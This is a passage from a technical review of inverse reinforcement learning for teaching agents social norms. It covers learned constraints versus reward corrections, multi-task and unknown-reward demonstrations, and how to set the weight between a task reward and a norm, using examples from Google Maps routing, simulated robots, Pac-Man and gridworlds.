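An explicit model of errors can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 40 of 100 couriers stop for the injured man. If all of them saw him, the softmax model puts driving past 0.4 points ahead of stopping. But if video of the drivers shows that only 50 looked in his direction, and we assume the others didn't know he was there, then 40 of the 50 who could have stopped did so, and the model puts stopping 1.4 points ahead.

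Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge one another's values and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions they did not get from observation alone. A designer can use the same judgements by asking people which recorded actions they regret. This won't settle everything, because people's accounts of their own values change even with the order of the questions.

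Keeping a known task reward avoids the problem for the task, where the designer states what she wants, but not for norms. A human policy estimated from these 100 couriers favours driving past, mostly because 50 of them never looked, and it will bias the robot towards driving past even if nobody infers a reward from it.

### Learning how much people share

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of a 2023 preprint, applies IRL to a norm rather than a skill. It tests whether an agent can learn how generous a group of people is by watching them play a game.

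They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which a cook puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl with the soup and delivers it for 10 points. Two cooks worked in separate halves of a kitchen. The left-hand cook had onions close by, while the right-hand cook had to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook could put an onion on a counter between the two halves for the other to use, but this left her less time for her own soups. Participants did not know that a program controlled the other cook, which called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

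Participants played three 60-second rounds. They had the easy side in the first and third rounds and the hard side in the second, when the program shared onions with a randomly chosen half of them. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. Participants who received onions in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as in the first, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

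The difference between the groups was statistically significant but less than half the standard deviation within either group, so a participant's group is a poor guide to how much that person will share. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of culture, because the groups differed in other ways. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants and 22% of the White ones, and both gender and political leaning were associated with how people played. This matters less for the IRL test, because the agent only has to reproduce the average behaviour of whichever people it watched.

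To train the agents, Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round into 2,958 recordings, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when she put it down. In 476 of them, the onion went to the other cook. They then ran a neural-network version of the maximum-entropy method, whose inputs were 18 numbers such as the cook's distance from the stove and whether there was an onion on the shared counter. They inferred one reward from each group's recordings and, for comparison, one from only the recordings with sharing and one from only those without.

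They measured generosity by dividing the average reward for a sharing trip by the average reward for a cooking trip. The ratio was highest for the agent trained only on sharing, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on cooking. Both groups' rewards put a high value on onions in one's own pot, and the Latino group's reward put more value on the other cook having one.

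Next they moved the walls, the onions and the starting positions to make six new kitchens, and applied the same rewards without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the kitchens, more in two and about the same in one. The Latino-trained reward had the higher sharing ratio in all six, so the order of the two groups stayed the same when the layout changed. This is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the ratio compares the values the reward assigns to sharing and cooking, not how many onions an agent gives away.

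In the last test, an agent with a regular income decided at each of 100 steps whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers translated "the other cook has an onion" into "the other agent has money" by hand and kept the inferred values. Having money oneself was worth 1 in both groups, while the other agent having money was worth 0.27 with the Latino-trained reward and 0.08 with the White-trained one. The researchers also added by hand a penalty of 1 point for running out of money. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one.

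The study did not have people play the new kitchens or the donation game, so it cannot show that the agents generalised as people would. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because the inferred values differ by a factor of more than three, while the groups' sharing rates differed by a factor of 1.7. Oliveira and colleagues also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving custom.

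A known reward plus human data would also have suited the kitchen, because the designer already knows the task reward, 10 points per soup, and needs human data only to learn about the sharing. Oliveira and colleagues did not try this or train a cloned policy, which they say would also have reproduced each group's average behaviour in the original kitchen. Comparing the methods in the six new kitchens would have shown whether inferring the whole reward was worth the effort.

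### Choosing routes in Google Maps

Route planning suits IRL unusually well. The map gives the states and transitions, drivers leave records of their trips, and nobody can easily write down how they trade time against tolls, hills and awkward turns. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each road segment and turn with 22 features and trained on about 1,850 trips. For 53% of 7,403 other trips, the predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's route. Predicting the fastest route met that threshold for 43% of trips.

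*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same idea to the world's roads. The map had 200 million states, and the training data contained 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. Training the final reward took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 1.4 years. The share of driving routes that exactly matched the ones people drove rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The relative gain was 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which data covered fewer cities. Barnes (2023) reports in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the learned reward also improved routes in live experiments with users.

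The demonstrations cost Google very little extra, since the app had already recorded them. But the app had suggested a route to each of these drivers, so the records probably reflect the app's advice as well as the drivers' preferences.

A test in nine cities and metropolitan areas shows where the gain came from:

| How the system scores roads | Driving routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
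| Travel time plus penalties set by hand | 42.7% |
| IRL with a neural network that reads road features | 46.3% |
| IRL with a separate number for every road segment | 49.3% |
| IRL with both | 50.3% |

More than half of the improvement over the hand-set penalties came only after the system could store a separate number for each road segment. Those numbers correct the map one road at a time and don't apply to new roads. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less. A neural-network version of the maximum-entropy method reached 50.1% with the same kind of reward, and the new algorithm's main advantage was training 70% faster.

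All the IRL models also started from the hand-set penalties and adjusted them. So what its developers describe as the largest published use of IRL in a real setting is close to the other approach, in which people write the reward and use data on human behaviour to correct it. The main difference from ethics shaping or a KL penalty is that the correction ends up in the reward itself, where engineers can read it.

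### Reading and reusing the result

In Nottingham, the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour because a gate made the direct road look private. The gate is almost never closed and drivers went through it, so IRL gave that segment a large positive correction. Engineers could find the map error by looking for the segments where the learned and hand-written scores disagreed most. A cloned policy might also have sent drivers the right way, but it would not have shown that the gate was the problem.

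Interpreting an inferred reward is riskier when the designer cannot check it against the world. In Abbeel and Ng's driving test, the weights for the careful style look sensible, with −0.077 for a collision and +0.032 for the right-hand lane. For the style that ignored other cars and stayed in the middle lane, the weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.009. Someone reading only the weights might conclude that this driver liked crashing, but she was indifferent to crashes, and the positive weight is a by-product of matching the totals from her driving. Rounding the weight to zero would remove the error here, but not in the case of the walker who seems to love shade.

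Reusing a learned reward works best when only the goal changes. Google stores one score per road segment, and an ordinary search finds the best route between any two points. A policy would need separate instructions for every destination, which would multiply its size by the number of states. Reuse worked less well across regions. A reward learned in one region and applied to another matched fewer routes than a reward learned there.

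Fu and colleagues tested a harder change, which altered the effects of the agent's actions. They inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with the remaining legs, scoring 130. A policy copied from the original robot failed to move forward and scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the inferred reward preserved the goal but lost much of the performance. In a maze where a wall had moved, only agents trained on the state-only reward reached the target consistently. On tasks where nothing changed, restricting the reward to states lowered performance, cutting a simulated two-legged runner's score from 1,840 to 892. All the demonstrations came from programs, so these tests involve no human mistakes or norms.

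A designer who already has a task reward can reuse it without any of this, and only needs the norms to carry over. IRL has an advantage in carrying them over. Ethics shaping counts actions state by state, and a cloned human policy gives the robot bad guidance when the same actions no longer have the consequences they had for people. But of the three tests of reuse, only Google's compared the results with what people did in the new place, and the reward was less accurate there. Before relying on an inferred norm in a new setting, the designer should record some people there and check that the reward predicts what they do.

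## Learning only the rules that the task reward leaves out

A designer who trusts a robot's task reward can keep it and use human demonstrations to infer only what it omits. If couriers keep walking round a private garden when cutting across it would score more, something other than the task reward is keeping them out. The designer can add the missing rule as a *constraint*, which forbids the robot from crossing the garden however much it would gain, or as a *reward correction*, which deducts enough points for crossing to make the couriers' route the best one.

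Most methods of this kind need demonstrations from people whose task reward the designer knows, because otherwise she can't tell how much reward they gave up to follow a rule. For example, joggers who stay out of a garden may have had no reason to go in.

### Finding the constraint that best explains a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model, in which each extra point multiplies the odds of a trip by e. Their algorithm has four steps:

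1. Use the task reward to predict how often people would make each possible trip if nothing were forbidden.
2. For each candidate constraint, add up the predicted probability of the trips it would rule out. Discard any candidate that rules out a trip somebody made.
3. Adopt the candidate with the highest total.
4. Update the predictions and repeat, until another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

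Suppose a courier can reach a door by three routes, and all five recorded couriers took the pavement.

| Route | Score | Predicted share, nothing forbidden | Predicted share, garden forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 72% | 0% |
| Pavement | 9 | 27% | 95% |
| Alley | 6 | 1% | 5% |

If nothing is forbidden, the chance that all five would choose the pavement is about 0.13%. Forbidding the alley hardly changes this, but forbidding the garden raises it to 78%, so the algorithm infers that the garden is forbidden.

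Forbidding the alley as well would raise the figure to 100%. But the alley is slow, so the task reward already explains why nobody used it. Scobee and Sastry therefore stop adding constraints when the next one would reduce the KL divergence between observed and predicted trips by no more than a threshold, 0.1 in their main results. Here the garden constraint reduces it by 1.28 and the alley constraint would reduce it by only 0.05, so the alley stays open. Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would eventually forbid everything the couriers did not do, as Scheutz and Little's agent does.

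In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm used 100 demonstrations to find forbidden squares, moves and types of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was in the bottom right corner and demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. A robot sent to the top left corner would therefore break the rule. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm produced many false constraints.

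Scobee and Sastry then tested it on 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They inferred a reward from walks without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that would explain the detours. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it did not mark every blocked square and it marked three that were clear.

This version has a serious weakness for learning norms, because a single violation in the data keeps it from learning the rule. If a sixth courier crosses the garden, the algorithm can no longer forbid crossing it. If nine couriers in ten stop for an injured person, the one who drives past prevents the algorithm from learning that driving past is wrong.

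### Replacing the list with a neural network

Checking every candidate rule is impossible when the state is a long list of positions and speeds. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) train a network that gives each action in each state a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They train an agent on the task reward under the network's current constraint, then compare its behaviour with the demonstrations. The network learns to allow what the demonstrators do and forbid what only the agent does, and the cycle repeats. An extra training term favours values near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

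One of their tests had a loophole like the one that leads the delivery robot to shuffle back and forth. An agent was supposed to drive clockwise round a track and earned 3 points whenever it moved onto certain squares. It learned to move on and off one of those squares instead. With a constraint learned from an agent that drove round the track properly, it stopped doing this.

They also taught two simulated walking robots to stay out of a region behind the starting point, even though walking backwards into it would have been an easy way to earn reward. For comparison, they trained robots with a learned correction added to the task reward. Both methods matched the demonstrator.

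The methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues reused what they had learned from the four-legged robot as a constraint on two other robots, a version of the same robot with two legs disabled and a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Only the method designed to learn constraints produced robots as good as the demonstrator. The constraint taken from the learned correction prevented violations, but it forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than ones trained without a constraint.

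### Turning the constraint into a correction

Learning a constraint this way involves three optimisations, one inside another. Let π_E be the demonstrators' policy and J(π, r) the expected total of r under policy π. The problem is

max over c, max over λ, min over π of: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

- **The policy π** maximises the task reward r minus λ times a learned cost c.
- **The multiplier λ** sets the price of the cost. It rises while the policy breaks the limit.
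- **The cost c** changes so that it penalises the agent's behaviour more than the demonstrators'.

An error in any of the three steps can cause errors in the other two. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the middle step, which sets the multiplier, is often unnecessary. A cost of 2 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 6 with a multiplier of 1, so an algorithm that can learn a cost of any size doesn't need the multiplier. It can learn r − c by ordinary IRL, holding the task reward r fixed. The learned part, −c, is then a correction to the task reward.

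The proof requires that if the algorithm can represent a cost, it can also represent every positive multiple of that cost. Anwar and colleagues' network can't do this because its outputs can't exceed 1. Hugessen and colleagues used networks without that limit, although their basic version clipped the learned cost at 20 to keep training stable.

They compared their method with a constraint method based on Anwar and colleagues' algorithm, using five simulated robots whose constraints mostly limited where they could go. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and summarised each with four statistics, including the mean and median.

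The basic version generally earned more reward than the constraint method, though not always by a statistically significant margin. It had significantly fewer violations on three of the four summaries. An improved version earned significantly more reward on all four and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of the improvement in reward came from penalising any cost the network assigned to the demonstrators' behaviour. Results for individual robots varied widely between training runs, and two of the five showed no clear difference in reward.

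The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Hugessen and colleagues tried the constraint method with their own choice of algorithm and could not get it to work well. They conclude that corrections can compete with constraints, but don't claim that corrections are always better.

They also tested demonstrations that included violations, which matters for norms that people sometimes break. For one robot, they used datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations were unsafe. Both methods still kept violations near zero. The correction earned more reward, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the demonstrations were unsafe.

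### How many samples each version needs

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived upper limits on the number of samples that each version needs. To collect one sample, the designer picks any state and action, sees what happens next, and learns what an expert would do in that state. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limits are:

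- **Correction:** 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)
- **Constraint:** γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, and ε is the permitted error. The constraint formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Yue and colleagues attribute this factor to an extra estimate needed to learn a constraint: whether each action the expert avoided would have earned more than the expert's own choice. If it would have, the algorithm infers that the action is forbidden, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. To learn a correction, the algorithm only has to make the expert's choice score at least as well as the others.

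The constant σ can widen the gap further. It grows with the largest possible cost and reward, and when some actions earn almost exactly as much as the expert's, because it is then hard to tell whether they earn more or less. If the largest reward, the largest cost and the smallest non-zero difference in earnings are all 1, the constraint limit at γ = 0.9 is about 970 times the correction limit. If the smallest difference is 0.1 instead, the ratio is about 93,000.

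These figures overstate how many samples a designer should expect to need. They give a number that is enough, but a constraint method may need far fewer. A designer can also rarely ask an expert about any state she chooses, so the formulas don't translate directly into hours of recording. The formulas also don't show that keeping a known reward saves samples, because the corresponding limit for inferring the whole reward is a quarter of the limit for inferring a correction.

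### When the rewards change

Yue and colleagues illustrate a drawback of corrections with two paths. One is worth 2 points but passes through an unsafe place, and the other is safe and worth 1. The expert takes the safe path, so the algorithm has to deduct more than 1 point for the unsafe place, say 1.1.

| | Unsafe path | Unsafe path after correction | Safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the algorithm learned | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
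| After the rewards shift | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Shifting each path's value by 0.1 is enough to send the agent through the unsafe place. A constraint against entering that place would still prevent this. Deducting 10 points would also have worked here, but the demonstrations show only that the deduction must exceed 1, not by how much. The next section discusses how to choose its size.

Yue and colleagues tested both versions in four simulated 7-by-7 grids, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden squares. While the algorithms were learning, the goal was worth 1 point and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. The correction reached the expert's level of reward and safety sooner. Yue and colleagues then raised the goal's value to 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in the four grids and doubled the rate of random moves to 10%. The corrected agents entered forbidden squares in all four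 grids, while the constrained agents learned to avoid them and got about as much reward as the expert.

Multiplying the reward by 15 is a harsh test of a fixed penalty, but smaller changes also caused failures. In one grid, Yue and colleagues changed only the goal's value and used a *soft* constraint, which limits the expected total cost of visits to forbidden squares without banning them outright. The correction was safe at goal values up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 upwards, while the constraint was safe at every value tested, up to 2. With a simulated running robot, a 10% rise in rewards and some noise in its observations made the correction fail.

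Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint protects the agent only from dangers that the expert gave up reward to avoid in the original setting. If a dangerous action offered no extra reward there, the constraint may not prevent it in a new setting.

A learned soft constraint can also fail in a new environment where actions have different effects. Suppose the rule limits the expected cost of a trip to 0.8, and the true cost of crossing a square is 1. An algorithm might infer a cost of 0.85, since this is enough to explain why the expert never crosses. In the new environment, the agent slips sideways and misses the square 10% of the time. The agent then estimates the expected cost of trying to cross as 0.765, which is within the limit, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which exceeds it.

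Hugessen and colleagues had already suggested a way to keep the correction's simpler training without this weakness. The designer learns the rule as a correction, then uses it as a constraint in the new task, where the algorithm finds a new multiplier. In the two-path example, this would mean treating the place with the 1.1-point deduction as off limits. They argue that this loses nothing, because the two methods learn the same cost apart from its scale. But their experiments did not include a new task, and when Anwar and colleagues turned a learned correction into a constraint, it was much too strict. Anwar and colleagues' correction came from an older method, so the idea may still work with the newer method, but it needs testing before a designer relies on it.

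### Why people with different goals help

If every recorded courier is going to the same door, the records contain only a few streets. The algorithm has little evidence that the other streets are allowed, and may forbid them. This happens easily, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, because training methods usually make the agent explore a little, so it sometimes goes where the demonstrators did not. Forbidding all those places is the easiest way for the algorithm to separate the agent's behaviour from theirs.

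They propose learning one constraint from several tasks. A street that is no use for one delivery may be on the way to another, so the routes people take to different destinations show which streets are open. The algorithm trains a separate agent on each task's known reward and requires all the agents to obey the same constraint. It then adjusts the constraint using the behaviour of all the agents and demonstrators.

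Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a maze of 100 squares, 36 of them walls. The robot could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators did not. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different square of the right-hand column. With demonstrations from one task, the algorithm found all the walls but also marked 15 open squares as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Learning a separate constraint from each task and averaging the ten produced 16 false walls. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together classified every square correctly.

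Ten tasks were enough in this maze, but a guarantee of finding the exact rule takes many more. Kim and colleagues' proof requires one suitable task for every combination of state and action, so a grid of 100 squares with four moves would need 400 tasks. In each task, following the rule must also reduce the demonstrator's reward. A weaker guarantee needs fewer tasks. If future tasks resemble the recorded ones, an agent that follows the learned constraint will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average, though it could still be unsafe in an unusual task.

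### When the designer does not know people's goals

Kim and colleagues' method requires knowing each demonstrator's task reward, but a designer with footage of a busy street doesn't know these rewards. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require them.

They first show why the designer can't learn one penalty for everybody. Suppose a rule lets couriers cross a lawn on at most half their trips. Crossing earns one courier 1 point and another 3 points, so both cross exactly half the time. To explain why a courier crosses the lawn and goes around it equally often, a penalty has to cancel her gain exactly. The first courier needs a penalty of 1 point and the second needs 3, so no single penalty fits both. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each task its own multiplier.

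Lindner and colleagues' method lets a robot behave like any weighted average of the demonstrators, whatever they were trying to achieve. Suppose one courier rides fast for six minutes a day and never passes close to a pedestrian, while another never rides fast but makes four close passes a day. If both keep within the rules, and each rule limits a weighted sum of these two figures, then a robot that averages the two couriers, with three fast minutes and two close passes a day, must also be within the rules.

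The method excludes a robot with both six fast minutes and four close passes, because that combination is not an average of the demonstrators' records. It also excludes a robot with no fast minutes and no close passes, because nothing in the records shows that this is allowed. More varied demonstrators widen the range of permitted behaviour. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can safely permit more without further assumptions.

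In simulated grids, their method always produced safe agents, and with enough demonstrations it found the best safe behaviour. All three versions of IRL they tried were unsafe, including one that was given each demonstrator's reward and learned a shared penalty.

Another experiment used a simulated car at a crossroads. The car learned from cars turning left or right and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe and performed well after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the training program sometimes found no permitted way to drive, and the car stood still before the junction. The IRL cars usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances. They broke the rules much more often when given a new goal, probably because the penalty for breaking them was no longer the right size.

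Kim and colleagues object that an agent confined to averages of past behaviour may do very badly at a new task. The crossroads test shows such an agent can sometimes do well, but driving straight on has much in common with turning. A harder test would be to have a robot do something none of the demonstrators did.

These two studies support part of Wu and Lin's preference for varied data. Demonstrators with different goals make it easier to separate shared rules from the needs of one task, and the designer does not always need to know those goals. But both studies used demonstrations generated by programs, and neither compared the cost of collecting different kinds of data. Lindner and colleagues also require every demonstration to be safe, whereas Wu and Lin assume only that most behaviour is ethical.

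The variety also has to be of the right kind. If the designer describes behaviour partly by the number of parcels left at doors, every jogger scores zero, as does any average of joggers, so the robot is not allowed to deliver anything. The designer can leave deliveries out of the description, but then she has to decide herself which features matter to the norms. Kim and colleagues' method needs data from people who were tempted to break the rule.

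### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's brakes

Even ideal demonstrations may not reveal the rule itself. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who must not hit a tree. A careful driver avoids both hitting it and getting so close at high speed that she can no longer stop. She would behave the same way whether the rule forbade only hitting the tree or also forbade every situation in which a crash is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers the larger set of forbidden situations.

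This is useful if the agent moves as the demonstrator does, because the constraint applies while the agent can still stop. But the set of forbidden states depends on the demonstrator's vehicle. Suppose couriers ride at 6 metres per second on bicycles that can slow down by 3 metres per second every second. They need 6 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids being within 6 metres of a tree while heading for it at that speed. A robot with weaker brakes, which can slow down by only 2 metres per second every second, needs 9 metres. At 8 metres from the tree, it still obeys the constraint but can no longer stop in time. A robot with better brakes would be safe but would slow down earlier than necessary.

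Anwar and colleagues' constraint carried over to a damaged robot, perhaps because a walking robot can stop almost at once. A designer whose robot is faster or heavier than the demonstrators can't count on a learned constraint carrying over. If she can name the harm, such as hitting a tree or a person, she can write a rule against it by hand and calculate the danger zone from her own robot's speed and brakes. This calculation doesn't depend on the demonstrators' brakes, though it is difficult for complicated machines.

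## Setting the weight between the task and the norms

A designer who keeps the task reward has to decide how much weight to give a norm against it. The delivery robot loses 4 points by stopping to help the injured person, so it will stop only if helping is worth more than that. In ethics shaping, the scales c_n and c_p set this weight. In KL regularisation it depends on the penalty strength β, and in a reward correction it depends on the size of the deduction. A hard constraint makes the norm outweigh any amount of task reward, which is right for theft but too strict for a courtesy such as letting someone else through a door first.

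Human behaviour often shows only a range for the weight on a norm. If each step loses one point, and couriers make a four-step detour to help someone but refuse a 12-step one, helping is worth between 4 and 12 points to them. The designer can set the weight by hand, ask people to compare results, calculate the weight from a known score for the norm, or estimate it from demonstrations.

None of the following studies used real people. Where a method needed demonstrations or answers, a program supplied them.

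### Choosing the weight by hand

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The player earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for each ghost it eats. It loses 500 if a ghost catches it and 1 for every step. It can eat ghosts only for a short time after swallowing a capsule. Leaving them alone resembles following a norm because it lowers the highest possible score, from about 2,170 to 1,370.

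They trained two policies. The reward policy learned from the game's own score and averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. The norm policy learned from a reward that they inferred with IRL from 100 demonstrations. These came from a program that avoided ghosts but made a random move 3% of the time, to imitate human error. The norm policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

A *bandit algorithm*, which learns by trial and error which of several options pays best, then chose between the two policies at every step. It valued each choice at

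λ × (norm reward) + (1 − λ) × (task reward)

with expected future rewards included in both parts. The designer sets λ, the weight on the norm, between 0 and 1.

The agent ate many ghosts at weights up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The points at stake for each ghost explain most of this jump. After rescaling, the inferred reward deducted about 930 points per ghost, so eating one at weight λ changes the combined score by 200(1 − λ) − 930λ, which is positive when λ is below about 0.18 and negative when it is above. The observed threshold is slightly higher, probably because the bandit also counts future rewards. Every ghost is worth the same 200 points, so eating them stops being worthwhile at the same weight for all of them.

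A designer who raises the weight in small steps will therefore see little improvement until the behaviour changes completely. If she stops after trying 0.1 and 0.2, she will wrongly conclude that the norm reward doesn't work. She will also struggle to find a weight that halves the number of ghosts the agent eats. Once she has found the threshold, she should choose a weight well above it. By the same arithmetic, increasing the bonus for a ghost from 200 to 250 points would raise the threshold by about 0.035, probably making a weight of 0.22 too low.

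On a real street the change would be more gradual, because helping one person might take two extra steps and helping another might take 20. The robot would start helping each of them at a different weight on the norms. The designer can therefore choose the weight more directly, by deciding on the longest detour the robot should make and setting the weight to match.

At moderate weights, the Pac-Man agent followed the reward policy until it swallowed a capsule, then followed the norm policy until the ghosts became dangerous again. Noothigattu and colleagues preferred switching policies to training one policy on the sum of the two rewards because switching lets the designer see which policy is in control at any moment. But Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* that switching doesn't necessarily optimise both goals jointly.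 For example, the agent can't take an action that serves both fairly well if neither policy would choose it.

### Asking people to compare results

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns the weights from people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour. It first uses adversarial IRL to infer a separate reward from each demonstrator, then trains an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards and the task reward. From time to time, the program shows a person two of the agent's runs and asks which is better. It updates its estimate of the weights using Bayes' rule and continues training with the new average weights.

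The method assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher weighted score, but sometimes don't. The probability of preferring run A to run B is

e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose helping the injured person could be worth 2, 6 or 10 points, all equally likely at first. The program asks whether the robot should make a four-step detour to help, and the person being asked says yes. It then asks about an eight-step detour, and the answer is no.

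| Value of helping | Before asking | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33% | 6% | 12% |
| 6 points | 33% | 44% | 77% |
| 10 points | 33% | 50% | 12% |

The first answer makes 2 points unlikely but does little to distinguish 6 from 10, so the second question has to involve a longer detour. MORAL chooses such questions automatically. From pairs of runs sampled during training, it picks the pair for which either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

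Peschl and colleagues tested this in a small simulated building with a fire and six lost people. The task reward rewarded the agent only for time spent at the fire extinguisher. The norm of rescuing people came from 50 demonstrations by a program that saved as many as it could. Another program answered 25 questions about which of two runs was better, always choosing the one that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties. For comparison, they trained another agent on 1,000 such answers, with no demonstrations or task reward.

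| | MORAL | Comparisons alone |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of six | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Fire extinguished | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 0 |
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
| Environment steps | 6 or 9 million | 12 million |

The paper gives inconsistent step counts for MORAL. Its results table lists 3 million steps for IRL and 3 million for the second stage, the one with questions, but the text and the list of settings give 6 million for that stage alone. Either way, MORAL used fewer steps than the other method.

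Both agents saved nearly everyone, but MORAL spent far more time on the fire. This is expected, since MORAL had the task reward and the other agent had to learn about the fire from tie-breaks. MORAL replaced 975 comparisons with 50 demonstrations, so it would save human time only if a demonstration took less than about 20 times as long as a comparison. Ten of its 25 comparisons were enough for it to save everyone consistently, and the other 15 mostly increased the time it spent on the fire.

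In a larger test, an agent had to deliver parcels, help people and clean floors in a room with vases. One set of demonstrations showed helping and another showed cleaning, and the demonstrators avoided the vases in both. MORAL asked 25 questions per agent and produced agents that closely matched a wide range of requested priorities. But agents that put more weight on deliveries also broke more vases, because the delivery reward didn't account for vases. Someone who answers questions about deliveries and cleaning may therefore also unknowingly decide how careful the agent is with vases.

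Real people would answer less consistently than these programs. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agents matched the requested priorities much less closely. Even with 30% random answers, though, agents given well-chosen questions did slightly better than agents given perfect answers to randomly chosen questions.

Peschl and colleagues also tested what would happen if somebody maliciously preferred whichever run broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both learned rewards discouraged breaking vases, and MORAL doesn't allow negative weights, so no answer could turn this into encouragement. However, the test left out the delivery reward. As they acknowledge, the protection holds only if every reward in the sum leads to safe behaviour, so a designer who includes a task reward that ignores vases can't rely on it.

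Another weakness of the learned rewards was that performance fell when Peschl and colleagues used them to train agents from scratch. This suggests that the rewards were reliable mainly in situations the original agent had visited. Asking more questions about the weights would not fix this, because a weight only changes how much a faulty reward counts.

MORAL is closely related to KL regularisation. Peschl and colleagues prove that, without a task reward, MORAL's best policy minimises the weighted average KL divergence from the maximum-entropy models of the demonstrators' behaviour. When the designer adds a task reward, the answers to MORAL's preference queries in effect set a separate penalty strength for each demonstrator, so she doesn't have to choose β by trial and error.

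### Calculating the weight

A designer who can already score behaviour against the norms can calculate the weight without asking anyone. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start with a known *ethical reward*, which deducts points for breaking norms and adds points for good deeds. They call a policy ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as many points for good deeds as possible. They then calculate how much weight the ethical reward needs for every optimal policy to be ethical.

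In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another pedestrian, or take it to a bin. The task reward is 20 points at the destination and −1 everywhere else. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the pedestrian and +1 for using the bin. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find all the policies that are optimal at some weight.
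2. Pick the two with the highest ethical scores.
3. Calculate the weight at which the more ethical one overtakes the other.

| Policy | Task score | Ethical score | Optimal when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never throw it at the pedestrian | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last policy beats the second when 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w, that is, when w is above 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 7.1, and a standard learning algorithm converged on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

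They look for the smallest weight that works because they want to change the original reward as little as possible. But a weight of 7.1 is fragile because it is so close to the threshold. If every task reward rose by 2%, the threshold would rise to 7.14, and the agent would go back to throwing the rubbish aside when nobody was in the way. The corrected agent in the earlier two-path example failed for the same reason. In the rubbish example, a weight of 14 would produce the same behaviour and keep working until the task rewards doubled. A designer who is sure that a norm should always come first can therefore set the weight well above the threshold.

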